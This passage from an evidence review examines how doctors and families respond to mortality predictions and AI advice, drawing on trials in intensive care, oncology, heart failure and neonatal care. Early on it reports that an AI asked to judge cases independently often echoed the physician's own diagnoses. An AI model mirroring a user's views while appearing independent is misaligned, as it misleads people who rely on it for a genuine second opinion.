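How far this result argues against making the clinician go first depends on how good the AI is. The AI alone averaged 87%, better than the physicians alone, so anything that drew physicians towards its answers would tend to raise their scores. Anchoring on the AI would therefore produce the same advantage. The researchers did not plant wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show which order better protects a physician from a bad one. Going first did not fully protect physicians either, since in 12 cases they did worse on the final diagnosis and next steps after consulting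 the AI than they had alone, though they did better in 52.

The trial also found that physicians' answers anchored the AI. The researchers had told it to analyse each case independently, but when it received the physician's answers with the case, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. Physicians who believed they were getting an independent second opinion were therefore often getting their own diagnoses back. When the AI analysed the case without seeing any answers, its list included all three of a physician's diagnoses in only 3% of the sampled cases.

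If the medical notes already describe a patient's outlook as hopeless, a language model's prediction based on those notes could repeat that judgement as a low chance of survival. The doctor and family might then take the agreement as confirmation. A conventional mortality score avoids this problem because it does not use the doctor's opinion.

### Resuscitation at the limit of viability

The experiment closest to a moral decision used a fact sheet rather than an algorithm. In *Effect of written outcome information on attitude of perinatal healthcare professionals* (Papadimitriou, Tosello and Pfister, 2019), 102 people in Geneva received a fact sheet about extremely premature babies. About half were medical students, and the rest were paediatricians and neonatal nurses. Every sheet graphed the same data, but some showed the chances of survival and of avoiding complications, while others showed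 the risks of death and complications. The participants then read about five babies born at 23 to 27 weeks. For each baby, they estimated the chances of various outcomes and chose one of four approaches, ranging from comfort care alone to maximum resuscitation.

The wording affected people's estimates of the chance of survival without serious disability. At 23 weeks, those with the optimistic sheet put it at 17% on average, compared with 8% for those with the pessimistic sheet. The averages were 27% and 17% at 24 weeks, and 35% and 25% at 25 weeks.

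Both groups also estimated a higher risk of death than the Swiss guideline data on the sheets they had just read. At 25 weeks, where the data gave a 24% risk, their average estimates were 50% and 54%. Part of the gap at younger ages may reflect the particular babies in the cases, since the NICHD calculator gave an 89% risk of death at 23 weeks, close to the participants' estimates. But at 25 weeks the calculator gave 15%, so the participants seem to have been far too pessimistic at that age.

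Their choices mostly did not follow the change in belief. The table shows the share in each group who chose maximum resuscitation.

| Weeks of pregnancy | Optimistic sheet | Pessimistic sheet |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 16% | 31% |
| 24 | 46% | 53% |
| 25 | 82% | 78% |
| 26 | 98% | 88% |
| 27 | 98% | 94% |

At 23 weeks, the group that thought a good outcome twice as likely was less willing to attempt full resuscitation, though that difference could be due to chance. The only statistically significant difference was at 26 weeks, where the optimistic group favoured resuscitation more, even though the two groups had similar beliefs about survival without serious disability. The wording might have changed how they valued the same odds, which would matter a great deal for moral deference. But with five comparisons and only about 50 people in each group, the difference is at least as likely to be due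 to chance.

Differences between the participants seem to have mattered more than the wording. About 90% of the doctors and nurses preferred comfort care at 23 weeks, compared with 62% of the students. Participants with children were less inclined towards full resuscitation at 23 and 24 weeks than those without. Swiss guidelines generally recommended comfort care before 24 weeks, so many of the staff probably already had a firm threshold that a new graph was unlikely to change.

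This is evidence that clinicians can revise their beliefs about a baby's chances without changing their view of what to do. It is weaker evidence about predictions, because everyone received outcome data rather than a forecast for an individual baby. The researchers handed out the sheets in runs of ten, so one group may have contained more students than the other. Since students were more willing to resuscitate the youngest babies, an imbalance could have hidden an effect of the wording or produced the odd result at 23 weeks.

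## Whether predictions change the care real patients receive

Most of these experiments used written or past cases, so nobody's treatment depended on the answers. Since the 1990s, several studies have looked at what happened to hospital patients whose doctors received predictions. Two large trials found almost no effect on care, but an older British study found a large effect. Prompts based on predictions have worked in some hospitals and failed in others.

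### Severe head injury in four British units

Murray, Teasdale and colleagues followed 1,025 patients with severe head injuries in four British units before, during and after a period in which doctors received computer predictions of outcome (*Does Prediction of Outcome Alter Patient Management?*, 1993). Among patients with the worst predictions, the use of certain kinds of intensive care fell by 39%, so a measure previously given to half of them would have been given to about three in ten. Patients with good predictions received more of this care, but recorded decisions to limit treatment did not change.

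This combination is puzzling because giving a patient less intensive care is a way of limiting treatment. The doctors may have deferred to the predictions without saying so, and perhaps without noticing. A doctor who has read a forecast of death might not add the next measure when the patient gets worse, without ever deciding to give up on the patient. Each omission looks like an ordinary clinical choice, so nobody records it as a decision or has to raise it with the family. If so, a hospital that audits only formal decisions to withdraw treatment would miss most of a prediction's effect.

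Doctors who reasoned well could have produced the same figures. Intensive care is scarce, and a reliable forecast helps staff give it to the patients who can benefit. They would therefore do more for patients with good predictions, but so would doctors who followed the computer uncritically. To distinguish good reasoning from deference, we would need to know what the doctors did when a patient's condition contradicted the forecast.

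Formal decisions may also have stayed the same for more ordinary reasons. The doctors may already have been openly limiting treatment wherever they thought it right, in which case the predictions would have affected only less clear-cut cases. Formal decisions also usually involve relatives and colleagues, who may have given the predictions less weight.

The study compared different periods, so something else that changed in those years could explain the result. Following patients after the predictions stopped helps somewhat to rule out a steady trend, though doctors may also have remembered what the predictions had taught them. *Prognostic models* (1995), a commentary that cites the study as one of the few trials of such a model, warns of three biases in this kind of research. Filling in a checklist alone can improve care, people behave differently when they know researchers are watching,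 and doctors can apply what they learn from predictions to patients in the comparison group. The first two would be more likely to improve care for everyone than to reduce it for the patients with the worst outlook, so they do not explain the 39% fall very well.

If the missing care would have helped, the bleak forecasts were partly self-fulfilling.

### SUPPORT

The American trial SUPPORT gave doctors much more than a numerical prediction, as Connors, Dawson and colleagues describe in *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (1995). The researchers first observed 4,301 patients at five teaching hospitals. Only 47% of doctors knew when their patients wanted to avoid resuscitation, and doctors wrote 46% of do-not-resuscitate orders within two days of the patient's death.

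In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned 4,804 patients and their doctors, by specialty group, to an intervention or usual care. Doctors in the intervention group received estimates of the patient's chance of surviving to each day up to six months, the likely results of resuscitation and the chance of disability at two months. A specially trained nurse also talked repeatedly with the patient, family and staff to find out what the patient wanted and help them plan.

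None of this improved care. In the intervention group, 40% of patients discussed their preferences about resuscitation, compared with 37% in the control group. The intervention also did not improve the timing of do-not-resuscitate orders or reduce patients' pain, their use of hospital resources, or the time they spent in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death. Doctors' knowledge of their patients' wishes came closest to improving, with an adjusted ratio of 1.22, but the confidence interval (0.99 to 1.49) just included 1, the value for no effect.

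According to *Description of the SUPPORT Intervention*, the team had the prognostic report on time in 83% of cases on the third day. Patients' own reports of their preferences were harder to get, and were unavailable in 56% of cases in the first week. The nurses averaged 8.5 contacts with patients and 7.6 with surrogates, but only 3.5 with physicians. Many doctors therefore had a forecast but little information about the patient's wishes.

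*Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention* considers many explanations for the failure. Doctors may have found the nurses too easy to ignore, the intervention may have been too polite, or it may have presented its information badly. More radically, the paper suggests that trying to improve care through individual decisions was the wrong approach. In a commentary for CancerNetwork, Zhong and Lynn similarly argue that habitual patterns of care are probably much stronger than patients' choices. If so, the null result is poor support for the idea that doctors weigh predictions and sensibly discount them, because nobody may have been making a decision that a prediction could have influenced.

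SUPPORT also contradicts the British study less clearly than it seems to, because its results are averages. Suppose that a fifth of patients had very bleak predictions, that their time in intensive care fell by 39% as a result, and that nothing changed for the others. If both groups would otherwise have spent similar amounts of time in intensive care, the average would have fallen by about 8%. SUPPORT's estimate was a fall of 3%, with a confidence interval from a fall of 13% to a rise of 7%, so an effect of that size could have gone undetected. More care for patients with good predictions would have made the average fall even smaller.

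### One-year risk in heart failure

The REVEAL-HF trial comes closest to testing the effect of showing clinicians a prediction by itself. In *Alerting Clinicians to 1-Year Mortality Risk in Patients Hospitalized With Heart Failure*, Ahmad, Desai and colleagues (2022) randomised 3,124 patients in the Yale New Haven Health System between November 2019 and March 2021. For 1,590 patients, clinicians using the electronic record saw the patient's estimated risk of dying within a year. According to The Hospitalist, the estimate appeared as clinicians entered orders, beside a colour-coded bar with five categories from very low to very high.

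The alert made no detectable difference. In the alert group, 38.9% of patients died within a year or returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 39.3% under usual care. The groups did not differ significantly in heart failure drugs at discharge, implanted defibrillators or referrals to palliative care. The Hospitalist reports that doctors referred 15.6% of high-risk patients to palliative care with the alert and 23.4% without it. If the alert had prompted referrals, one would expect the first figure to be higher, but the groups were small and the gap could easily be due to chance.

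Some of the doctors probably discounted the prediction. Clinicians could say what they thought of each estimate, and according to 2 Minute Medicine, 63.6% were "not sure" about it and 29.3% thought it seemed appropriate. Ahmad acknowledged that many clinicians may pay little or no attention to alerts.

But most of the predictions gave doctors no reason to do anything differently. AJMC's *Heart Failure Prognosis Not Improved by Risk Score Prediction* (2022) reports that 25.1% of patients had a predicted risk below 5%, 48.7% were between 5% and 15%, and 20% were between 15% and 30%. Only about 6%, or roughly 100 patients in each group, were above 30%. Doctors therefore seldom saw a bleak forecast, and a trial like this has little chance of detecting how they respond to one.

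The forecasts also seem to have been too optimistic. Even if every patient had been at the top of their risk band, the average predicted risk would have been about 21%. According to 2 Minute Medicine, 27.1% of the alert group and 26.1% of the usual-care group died within a year. The model still ranked patients moderately well (AUROC 0.74). Clinicians who rejected an estimate called it too low three times as often as too high, so those who objected tended to be right. If doctors had deferred to the tool, many would have been falsely reassured.

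Ahmad's own explanation is that the alert came with no recommendation. In Healio's *REVEAL-HF* (2022), Ahmad argues for tying risk scores to recommendations because otherwise clinicians "do not know what to do with this information". If that is right, a doctor might have fully believed the risk score and still not changed the patient's treatment, much as the oncologists in the written-case experiment revised their survival estimates but kept their recommendations.

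### Predictions attached to prompts

In a University of Pennsylvania trial, *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) used predictions to try to get oncologists to hold more serious illness conversations, which cover what patients understand about their illness and what matters to them. An algorithm estimated each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Every week, clinicians received a link to a list of up to six patients due in clinic who had the highest risks of at least 10%. The list described them as patients "who may benefit" from a conversation. On the morning of the appointment, clinicians who had not opted out received a text reminder. A weekly email also compared each clinician's number of conversations with colleagues'.

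Nine clinics with 78 clinicians began receiving these prompts at different times, in random order. The share of high-risk patients' visits with a recorded conversation rose from 3.6% to 15.2%. The comparison with colleagues is unlikely to explain the rise by itself, because clinicians had been receiving a version of it for about a year before the trial and throughout the control period. But Manz and colleagues could not separate the effects of the list, the texts and the new emails, and they suspected that the opt-out texts mattered most.

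Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, extended the results to 40 weeks and 20,506 patients. The increase in conversations mostly lasted, and it also occurred among patients whom the algorithm had not flagged.

| | Control period | With prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations at visits by flagged patients | 59 of 1,754 (3.4%) | 510 of 3,765 (13.5%) |
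| Conversations at visits by other patients | 99 of 10,602 (0.9%) | 752 of 24,899 (3.0%) |
| Share of all conversations that were with flagged patients | 37% | 40% |

The last row, calculated from the other two, suggests that the programme led clinicians to talk to more patients of every kind but hardly changed the mix of patients they talked to. We would not expect this if the predictions for individual patients were the main cause of the change. The conversation counts in the emails covered all patients, which may explain some of the spillover. Manz and colleagues had suggested after the first 16 weeks that clinicians might also have become used to thinking about mortality risk.

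There is some evidence that the prompts changed treatment. Among patients who died, the share who received chemotherapy or a similar drug in their last 14 days fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. This was probably an improvement, since treatment that late seldom does much good, but the evidence is fragile. The raw figures give an odds ratio of about 0.7, while the published ratio, adjusted for clinic and period, is 0.25, so the estimated effect depends heavily on the statistical model. From week 17 every clinic had the prompts, which left none for comparison, and the last few weeks fell in the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic. The prompts had no detectable effect on deaths in hospital, intensive care in the last month of life or hospice use.

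Clinicians also responded unevenly. Li, Manz and colleagues (2022), in *Oncologist phenotypes and associations with response to a machine learning-based intervention*, sorted the trial's 42 oncologists into three groups by how they worked. Among high-risk patients, the probability of a recorded conversation rose from 3.1% to 20.7% for those seeing specialists with small practices, but only from 2.3% to 7.6% for those seeing busier specialists. Li, Manz and colleagues suggest that the specialists with small practices had more time to talk. This may be part of the explanation, but that group had only five oncologists, and the generalists, who saw the most patients, responded more than the busier specialists did.

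A later trial tested the social pressure separately from the prediction. *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* reports results for 4,450 patients at high risk of dying within 180 days. According to *Proceedings of the 16th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* (2024), clinicians in every group, including the control group, received messages naming their high-risk patients. Some clinicians also received comparisons with their colleagues, and some patients filled in a short questionnaire before the appointment to prepare for the conversation. Using both measures together brought a marginal improvement over the messages alone. Because every clinician knew which patients the algorithm had flagged, the trial cannot show the effect of that knowledge, but it suggests that peer comparison does not add much.

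The University of Missouri's alerts, which the university withdrew after 16 months, had less success. *A Machine Learning-Based Clinical Decision Support System to Improve End-of-Life Care* compares the 16 weeks before their introduction with the 43 weeks after it. Staff began recording more advance directives straight away, but the rate had been falling steeply and might have recovered anyway. Palliative care consultations and do-not-resuscitate orders did not increase. The study had no randomised control group, and the weak model, the design of the alerts and the hospital's systems may all have contributed to the failure. The model was poor at identifying the sickest patients, so staff who ignored its scores may have been exercising good judgement.

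### When hospital doctors disagree with an alert

Most of these studies counted actions without asking doctors whether they accepted the prediction. *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?* (Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from another US health system, has data on both. It covers 1,830 alerts from a deep-learning system that identifies inpatients at high risk of death and prompts discussions about the goals of care. Between December 2020 and December 2024, hospitalists, doctors who work only with hospital inpatients, marked whether they agreed with each alert.

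The doctors disagreed with 15.7% of the alerts. They disagreed more often about younger and less severely ill patients and about some diagnoses, such as COVID-19, so they were using more than the score. The 84% agreement rate could reflect deference, but it could equally mean that most of the flagged patients were obviously very ill.

The doctors' disagreement with the alerts did little to help predict who would die. Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues compared two ways of narrowing down the patients whose scores had passed the original cut-off of 25%. One kept only those for whom the doctor agreed with the alert, and the other raised the cut-off to 50%. Each had an AUROC of about 0.55 to 0.57 for death within 30 days, barely better than chance. This partly supports the warning by Dawes, Faust and Meehl that experts' exceptions to a formula seldom improve on it. But all the patients already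 had high scores, which made it hard to predict who among them would die, and the higher cut-off did no better than the doctors.

Patients were much more likely to have a recorded discussion, a palliative care referral or a change in their resuscitation status if the doctor had agreed with the alert. Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues conclude that agreement was critical for prompting action. Agreement may have had that effect, but a doctor who already planned to talk to the family would also have been more likely to click "agree". Statistical weighting can adjust for recorded differences, such as age and diagnosis, but not for a plan the doctor had not yet written down. The analysis also leaves out unanswered alerts, and the doctors who didn't respond to them may have been the least interested in the prediction.

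### Why some predictions changed care

Predictions seem more likely to change care when they are tied to a specific action. Pennsylvania's clinicians knew exactly what the list was for, whereas a heart failure doctor at Yale had to work out what a 12% risk implied. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Missouri's alerts were also meant to encourage particular kinds of care and achieved little, and the British predictions changed care without a comparable programme of prompts.

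Clinicians must also already want to take the action. Every clinician in the Pennsylvania trial had been trained in serious illness conversations at least three months before it began. They presumably thought such conversations were worthwhile but often failed to get round to them, so a well-timed reminder could help. A text message recommending a treatment they thought useless would probably have had much less effect.

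The British result may have more to do with the type of patient. Doctors treating a severe head injury must repeatedly decide how intensively to treat someone who may die or survive with a serious disability, and a very bad forecast bears directly on that decision. Few of the heart failure patients had such a forecast. If this explanation is right, predictions affect care most when the outlook is extreme and the right level of treatment is open to dispute, as in many decisions about withdrawing a ventilator. But the explanation rests on a single non-randomised study from more than thirty years ago, and the randomised trials had little power to test it.

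### Whether following a prompt is deference

An oncologist who starts a conversation after receiving a text message has not necessarily deferred to a prediction. The oncologist may not have assessed the patient's risk, leaving no judgment for the prediction to replace, or may have already believed the patient was dying. The prediction determined which patient the message was about, but the message prompted the conversation. If researchers had sent the same messages about randomly chosen patients and clinicians had responded just as often, we would know that the prediction contributed nothing to their response. Conversations with unflagged patients also rose, which hints that much of the effect came from the messages rather than the predictions.

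Even with the prompts, about 86% of visits by flagged patients led to no recorded conversation, so the oncologists were not simply obeying the prompts. Some clinicians probably judged that the patient was not ready, and others probably ran out of time.

The prompts' 10% cut-off did reflect a value judgement. A clinician who adopts it without thinking defers to the health system on a moral question, though a small one, since the patient can always decline the conversation.

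The effect of a prediction also depends on what happens if the doctor does nothing. The default in the Pennsylvania trial applied only to the text message. The clinician still had to begin a difficult conversation, so doing nothing meant that the conversation the programme was promoting didn't happen. A hospital could instead order a palliative care consultation automatically for every patient above a cut-off unless the doctor cancelled it. This would lead to many more consultations, but the increase would be little evidence of what doctors believed or valued, because a doctor who never read the prediction would produce the same result as one who accepted it. Intensive care for a severe head injury resembles this second arrangement in that withholding the next measure requires no action, so a doctor who has half accepted a bleak prediction can follow it by doing nothing.

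## How families respond to a predicted outcome

Relatives of critically ill patients often know what the doctor expects and still expect a better outcome. Most of the evidence on this concerns forecasts from doctors, not algorithms. The main exception is a 2019 trial in which families saw a statistical model's estimate for their own relative. Families seem to want a forecast and accept part of it, but they combine it with what they know about the patient and what they hope for, and few want it to determine the decision. Some go along with the medical team without being persuaded, which observers may take for deference.

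### What relatives base their own estimates on

Boyd, Lo and colleagues (2010), in *It's not just what the doctor tells me*, interviewed 179 surrogates for patients at high risk of death in four intensive care units in San Francisco. Only three said they based their view of the patient's chances entirely on what doctors had told them. The others also mentioned the patient's will to live, the illnesses the patient had already survived, how the patient looked, their faith or intuition, and a belief that their presence at the bedside might help. For some, these factors outweighed the doctor's forecast, but most tried to balance the two.

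This is a loose test of independence. A daughter who based her estimate almost entirely on what the doctor said, and slightly on her father's colour that morning, would not have counted among the three.

At the same hospital, White, Ernecoff and colleagues (2016), in *Prevalence of and Factors Related to Discordance About Prognosis*, measured how far surrogates' estimates differed from doctors'. On the patient's fifth day on a ventilator, the doctor marked the patient's chance of surviving the hospital stay on a scale from 0% to 100%. Within an hour, the surrogate did the same without seeing the doctor's answer, and also guessed what the doctor had put. Among 229 surrogates, 43% gave an estimate at least 20 points higher than the doctor's, and 10% gave one at least 20 points lower.

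Interviewers then asked the surrogates to explain their answers. Of the 71 who were more optimistic than the doctor, 34 spoke of a need to keep up hope, 24 said the patient had strengths the doctor did not know about, and 19 gave religious reasons. One surrogate said of the scale, "If I circle 50%, then it may come true." Some doctors told Christakis that they half-believed that making a forecast could make it come true.

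A surrogate who gives a figure more optimistic than the forecast may be expressing loyalty or hope rather than estimating a probability, and may privately be preparing for the patient's death. Researchers who treat the figure as a belief will conclude that the surrogate ignored the forecast, when the surrogate may only have declined to repeat it.

Knowledge of the patient is a better reason to depart from a forecast, and it can make families either more or less hopeful. Some surrogates were more pessimistic than the doctor because they knew about years of medical problems or thought the patient had little fight left. But having pulled through before is weaker evidence than it seems, because everyone who reaches intensive care has survived all their previous illnesses, so a history of recoveries does little to distinguish one patient from another.

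Surrogates' estimates still had some predictive value, with an AUROC for survival to discharge of 0.74, compared with 0.83 for the doctors. Some of the surrogates' accuracy probably came from the doctors, since 80% of surrogates had already discussed prognosis. The doctors' AUROC may overstate their accuracy, because 66 of the 75 patients who died did so after life support was withdrawn, and a pessimistic prediction could have helped cause the death it predicted.

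### Misunderstanding and disagreement

A surrogate can differ from the doctor by misunderstanding the forecast, by disagreeing with it, or both. Vick, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Decision-Making Communication and Prognostic Misunderstanding in the ICU*, give the example of a doctor who thinks a patient has a 20% chance of surviving a year. The surrogate thinks the doctor would say 50%, but personally believes 90%. The gap of 70 points then divides as follows:

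90 − 20 = (50 − 20) + (90 − 50).

The surrogate has misunderstood the doctor by 30 points and disagrees by another 40. A clearer explanation could correct the misunderstanding without resolving the disagreement.

White and colleagues had enough data to classify 110 of the cases in which the surrogate's and doctor's estimates were at least 20 points apart. Misunderstanding played a part in 103 of them and disagreement in 72. These figures may overstate the role of misunderstanding, because the researchers counted it even when a surrogate misjudged the doctor's estimate by only two points.

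Hope can lead families to misunderstand a prognosis. In a 2012 study by Zier and colleagues, 80 surrogates read statements that doctors commonly make and marked the chance of survival they took each one to mean. The typical surrogate took a "90% chance of surviving" to mean 90%, but took a "5% chance of surviving" to mean 15%, and about a quarter put it at 40% or more. A difference of that size could easily change a family's decision about whether to continue treatment. The scale leaves little room to guess below 5%, but that doesn't fully explain the pattern, because it also leaves little room to guess above 90%, and few surrogates marked that statement lower.

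The Hospitalist reports that Zier and colleagues interviewed 15 people whose interpretations had been especially far off. Seven had not realised that they were reading nearly every statement too optimistically, and could not explain why. Some of the others said they deliberately expressed optimism as long as any hope remained. The statements were hypothetical, so the bias may be stronger or weaker when the patient is a relative.

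If people do not notice the bias, asking them whether they understand will not reveal it. In a 2025 survey, *Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Life-Sustaining Treatment Communication*, 88% of 325 surrogates rated their own understanding as good or excellent, while 76% of 351 doctors rated surrogates' understanding as fair or worse.

Doctors contribute to the misunderstanding when they answer indirectly. *Effect of Intensivist Communication in a Simulated Setting on Interpretation of Prognosis* describes a randomised experiment in which relatives of people with chronic lung disease heard an intensive care doctor respond to a family member who asked what was most likely to happen. Relatives thought the doctor was more optimistic if the doctor answered indirectly or turned to the patient's goals than if the doctor answered directly. Turning to goals also made the relatives' own estimates more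 optimistic. The Buffalo hospital group's instruction to discuss goals without quoting a chance of dying may be kind, but it could leave families more hopeful than the doctor realises.

Directness has limits too. Whichever answer they heard, about three-quarters of the relatives were more optimistic than they thought the doctor was.

### A model's estimate for the family

*Effects of a Personalized Web-Based Decision Aid for Surrogate Decision Makers* (Cox, White and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a model's prediction could bring families and doctors closer to agreement. The trial included 277 patients, 416 surrogates and 427 clinicians in 13 intensive care units at five US hospitals. The patients had needed a ventilator for at least ten days.

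Surrogates in the intervention group used a website that estimated the patient's chance of surviving a year and explained the treatment options. They then answered questions about the patient's values, and the website used the answers to suggest a goal of care, such as prolonging life by all possible means or putting comfort first. Surrogates could change the suggestion. Clinicians received the result before a family meeting. The control group had usual care and a family meeting without the website.

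The website did not measurably narrow the gap between the two sides' estimates. The gap shrank by 1.7 points more than under usual care, with a confidence interval from 8.3 points more to 4.8 points less. The website also had no detectable effect on surrogates' psychological distress, patients' length of stay or deaths within six months.

In *Decision-Making in the ICU*, the palliative care doctor Rosielle (2019) reviewed the trial's supplements and found that the website had changed one thing. The last two rows below are Rosielle's approximate averages.

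| | With the website | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates' own estimate (median) | 86% | 92.5% |
| Surrogates' own estimate (average) | 70% | 70% |
| What surrogates thought the doctor believed (average) | 58% | 67% |

The doctors' and the model's estimates both averaged about 50%. Surrogates who used the website therefore had a better idea of what the doctor thought, but the website made little or no difference to what they thought themselves. The surrogates' average estimates are lower than the medians, presumably because most surrogates were very hopeful and a minority were not.

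The effect was small when measured roughly as weight of advice, which is how far people move from their starting estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the gap between them. If the control group's median of 92.5% is the starting estimate and the model's median of 56% is the advice, moving to 86% gives a weight of 0.18. With Rosielle's averages, the weight is about zero. The palliative care staff in Bruun and colleagues' trial gave an algorithm a weight of 0.44. The first two weights compare groups rather than one person's revisions, and even the 0.18 could be due to chance.

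Vick and colleagues found a similar split in recordings of 137 family meetings from the trial, some with the website and some without. Surrogates' typical error about the doctor's estimate fell from 22 points before the meeting to 15 afterwards, but their own median estimate barely moved, from 90% to 89.5%. Doctors also misjudged the surrogate's estimate by at least 20 points after 40% of the meetings.

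Rosielle concludes that forecasts do not sway many surrogates, and that doctors are wrong to expect shocked and grieving relatives to make these decisions. The trial is weaker evidence for the first claim than it looks. The families had already watched the patient survive for at least ten days, and a prediction on the first day might have influenced them far more. The control group also met doctors who could give forecasts, and some clinicians may have treated patients in both groups. Nobody showed surrogates the same figure as a doctor's opinion, so we do not know whether it mattered that the estimate came from a model.

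The surrogates were too optimistic, but perhaps by less than the medians suggest. On average, they gave patients a 70% chance of surviving one year. About 60% of the patients were alive at six months, so one-year survival was at most about 60%.

Many surrogates also did not defer to the website's suggestion about treatment. In the intervention group, 43% favoured a more aggressive option than their own account of the patient's preferences supported. They may have put their own wishes first, which would be a failure of substituted judgement. But the short questionnaire may also have missed something important about the patient, and a surrogate who noticed this and corrected the suggestion was doing the job properly.

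The website reduced surrogates' uncertainty about the decision by 0.4 points more than usual care did, on a five-point scale. This could be a chance result, since the study measured many outcomes. If the effect is real, something other than accepting the prediction caused it.

Doctors and families do not seem to agree more over time either. Douglas, Daly and Lipson followed 264 surrogates and 54 doctors in *Differences in Predictions for Survival and Expectations for Goals of Care* (2017). Disagreement about whether treatment should aim at survival or quality of life rose from 36% of cases to 55% over 15 days. Families who agreed to stop treatment had probably dropped out by then, which would raise the share of disagreements among those who remained. Both doctors and surrogates expected fewer deaths than occurred.

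Surrogates' optimism may keep some patients on life support for longer. A later multicentre study led by White linked this optimism to longer life support among patients who died. But that result covers only patients who died, so any optimism about their survival was bound to prove wrong. The same optimism may have kept other patients on treatment long enough to recover.

### Parents facing an extremely premature birth

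Parents facing threatened premature labour often arrive at the hospital unexpectedly and have no history of the baby to compare with a forecast. They might therefore rely on the forecast more than an adult patient's relatives would. Schwaberger, Urlesberger and Schmölzer (2021), in *Delivery Room Care for Premature Infants*, write that nobody had systematically analysed how using tools such as the NICHD calculator affects babies' outcomes. There is also little evidence on how a calculator's figure affects parents' choices.

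Gong, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *How to Best Convey Information About Intensive/Comfort Care to the Family Members*, tested the wording of outcome figures on 572 people who imagined a birth at 23 weeks. The participants were inpatients at a Chinese neurology department and patients' relatives, not parents facing such a birth. The researchers had hoped to recruit pregnant women and their families, but an ethics committee suggested a preliminary study in other people.

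Some participants read that 75 out of 100 babies would die with intensive care, while others read that 25 would survive. Both groups chose between intensive care and comfort care, then chose again with the figures given per 77,000 babies. After reading a longer description of the birth and the two kinds of care, they made both choices again. The table shows the share who chose intensive care.

| | Survival figures | Death figures |
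|---|---|---|
| Short description, per 100 babies | 94.7% | 90.7% |
| Short description, per 77,000 babies | 94.6% | 87.7% |
| Long description, per 100 babies | 81.8% | 81.4% |
| Long description, per 77,000 babies | 83.7% | 77.6% |

Gong and colleagues report a framing effect only for the question about 77,000 babies, and only when it followed the short description. As published, the death version of that question mentions 770 survivors with severe disabilities, while the survival version implies 7,700. This may be a misprint. If participants saw those numbers, the death version discouraged more people even though it described better prospects.

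The longer description had a larger effect, reducing support for intensive care by 9 to 13 points. Everyone read the short version first, so answering the same question twice could account for some of the change. 85% of participants preferred intensive care whatever the wording or level of detail. The wording of a figure seems to sway a small group who are close to switching their choice, but participants were deciding for an imaginary baby, which is easier than deciding for one's own.

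*Digital decision aid for prenatal counseling in imminent extreme premature labor* (van den Heuvel, Hogeveen and colleagues, 2022) describes a Dutch website for parents facing a birth at 24 weeks. The site shows survival statistics only if parents click to see them, because many parents want them but some do not. It helps parents weigh their values and does not recommend a choice. Its mortality figures are national rates, not predictions for one baby.

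This design spares parents a number they don't want to see, but those who never click may depend more on the doctor's account, which could itself be based on a calculator's estimate. The developers tested the site on 15 people, only three of whom were in hospital with threatened early labour. Both clinicians and women rated the site well, but the developers did not measure its effect on decisions.

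### What families want from a forecast

Families who doubt a forecast may still want to hear it. Moale, White and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Perspectives on the Communication and Support Processes*, interviewed 23 surrogates for patients with a tracheostomy, an opening in the windpipe that allows long-term ventilation. The surrogates wanted to know the range of possible futures and where the patient would probably fall within it. They wanted to hear the best and worst cases even when nobody could be sure what would happen. They also wanted staff to recognise them as the experts on the patient. One said that professionals who barely knew the patient could not say "what a fulfilling life for him would be".

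*Families' Experiences of Surrogate Decision-Making and Challenges of Shared Decision-Making* surveyed 41 relatives about the support they had hoped for from staff. More than half wanted a forecast, and only four wanted the professionals to decide.

These relatives invite factual guidance and mostly keep the moral decision for themselves, which is roughly what the ethics of surrogate decisions requires. But they discount forecasts unevenly. The surrogates in Zier and colleagues' study interpreted good news accurately and bad news too optimistically, whereas people simply weighing a forecast against other evidence should discount it in both directions. Such families are unlikely to defer to a bleak prediction, but they might be much more willing to accept a falsely hopeful one. The studies of intensive care families could not have detected this, because most of the forecasts were worse than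 the families' own.

### Trust in the people behind the forecast

A family that hears a prediction from a doctor also has to judge how the doctor arrived at it. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments in Germany, in which 489 and 570 people imagined themselves as patients at four eye appointments. In the first, participants rated their trust in the doctor's decisions at 5.00 out of 7 when an AI system had suggested a diagnosis, and 5.37 when it had only analysed or highlighted features of the images. In the second, the same difference appeared when the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together, but not when the doctor made an independent assessment first. Willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between the two kinds of AI support.

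Relatives might also trust a doctor more if the doctor examined the patient before looking at a mortality score, but this extrapolates from an imaginary eye appointment to a decision about a ventilator. That order may not produce the best judgement, since doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial did better on the final diagnosis and next steps if they saw the AI's analysis first.

Trust also depends on how the team has treated the family. Ray, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives of Black and White Family Members on Medical Decision Making*, interviewed 25 Black and 18 white surrogates in one health system in the southeastern United States. Some Black relatives, but no white relatives, reported feeling that the team was pushing them to accept its recommendation quickly. One Black woman, recalling the team's decision to remove her husband's defibrillator, said, "you all know it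 so I'm gonna have to go along with it". Another kept quiet because she feared her husband would get worse care if she questioned the staff.

Neither woman described being convinced, so their agreement is closer to outward compliance than to deference. A family could likewise keep its own estimate, as most surrogates in the Cox trial did, and still consent to what the team proposes.

Some Black relatives trusted the clinicians' skill but not their intentions. One accepted that the doctors were well trained but feared they would "give up on you too quick". Such a relative could believe a 10% forecast and still suspect the doctor's reasons for mentioning it. A computer's prediction might seem more impartial, or it might seem like one more argument for stopping treatment. Ray and colleagues did not ask about algorithms, so their interviews cannot show which reaction is more likely.

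How doctors asked families to withdraw life support could matter more than the prognosis. One daughter resisted doctors who wanted her to take her mother off life support quickly. She agreed after a new doctor told her to pray about it and gave her time, although nothing in her account suggests that the prognosis had changed.

These experiences come from a few dozen people at one institution, most of whom described them after the patient had left intensive care. Standard questionnaires might not detect such experiences in a larger group, since the median score for the doctors' communication was 10 out of 10 among both Black and white relatives.

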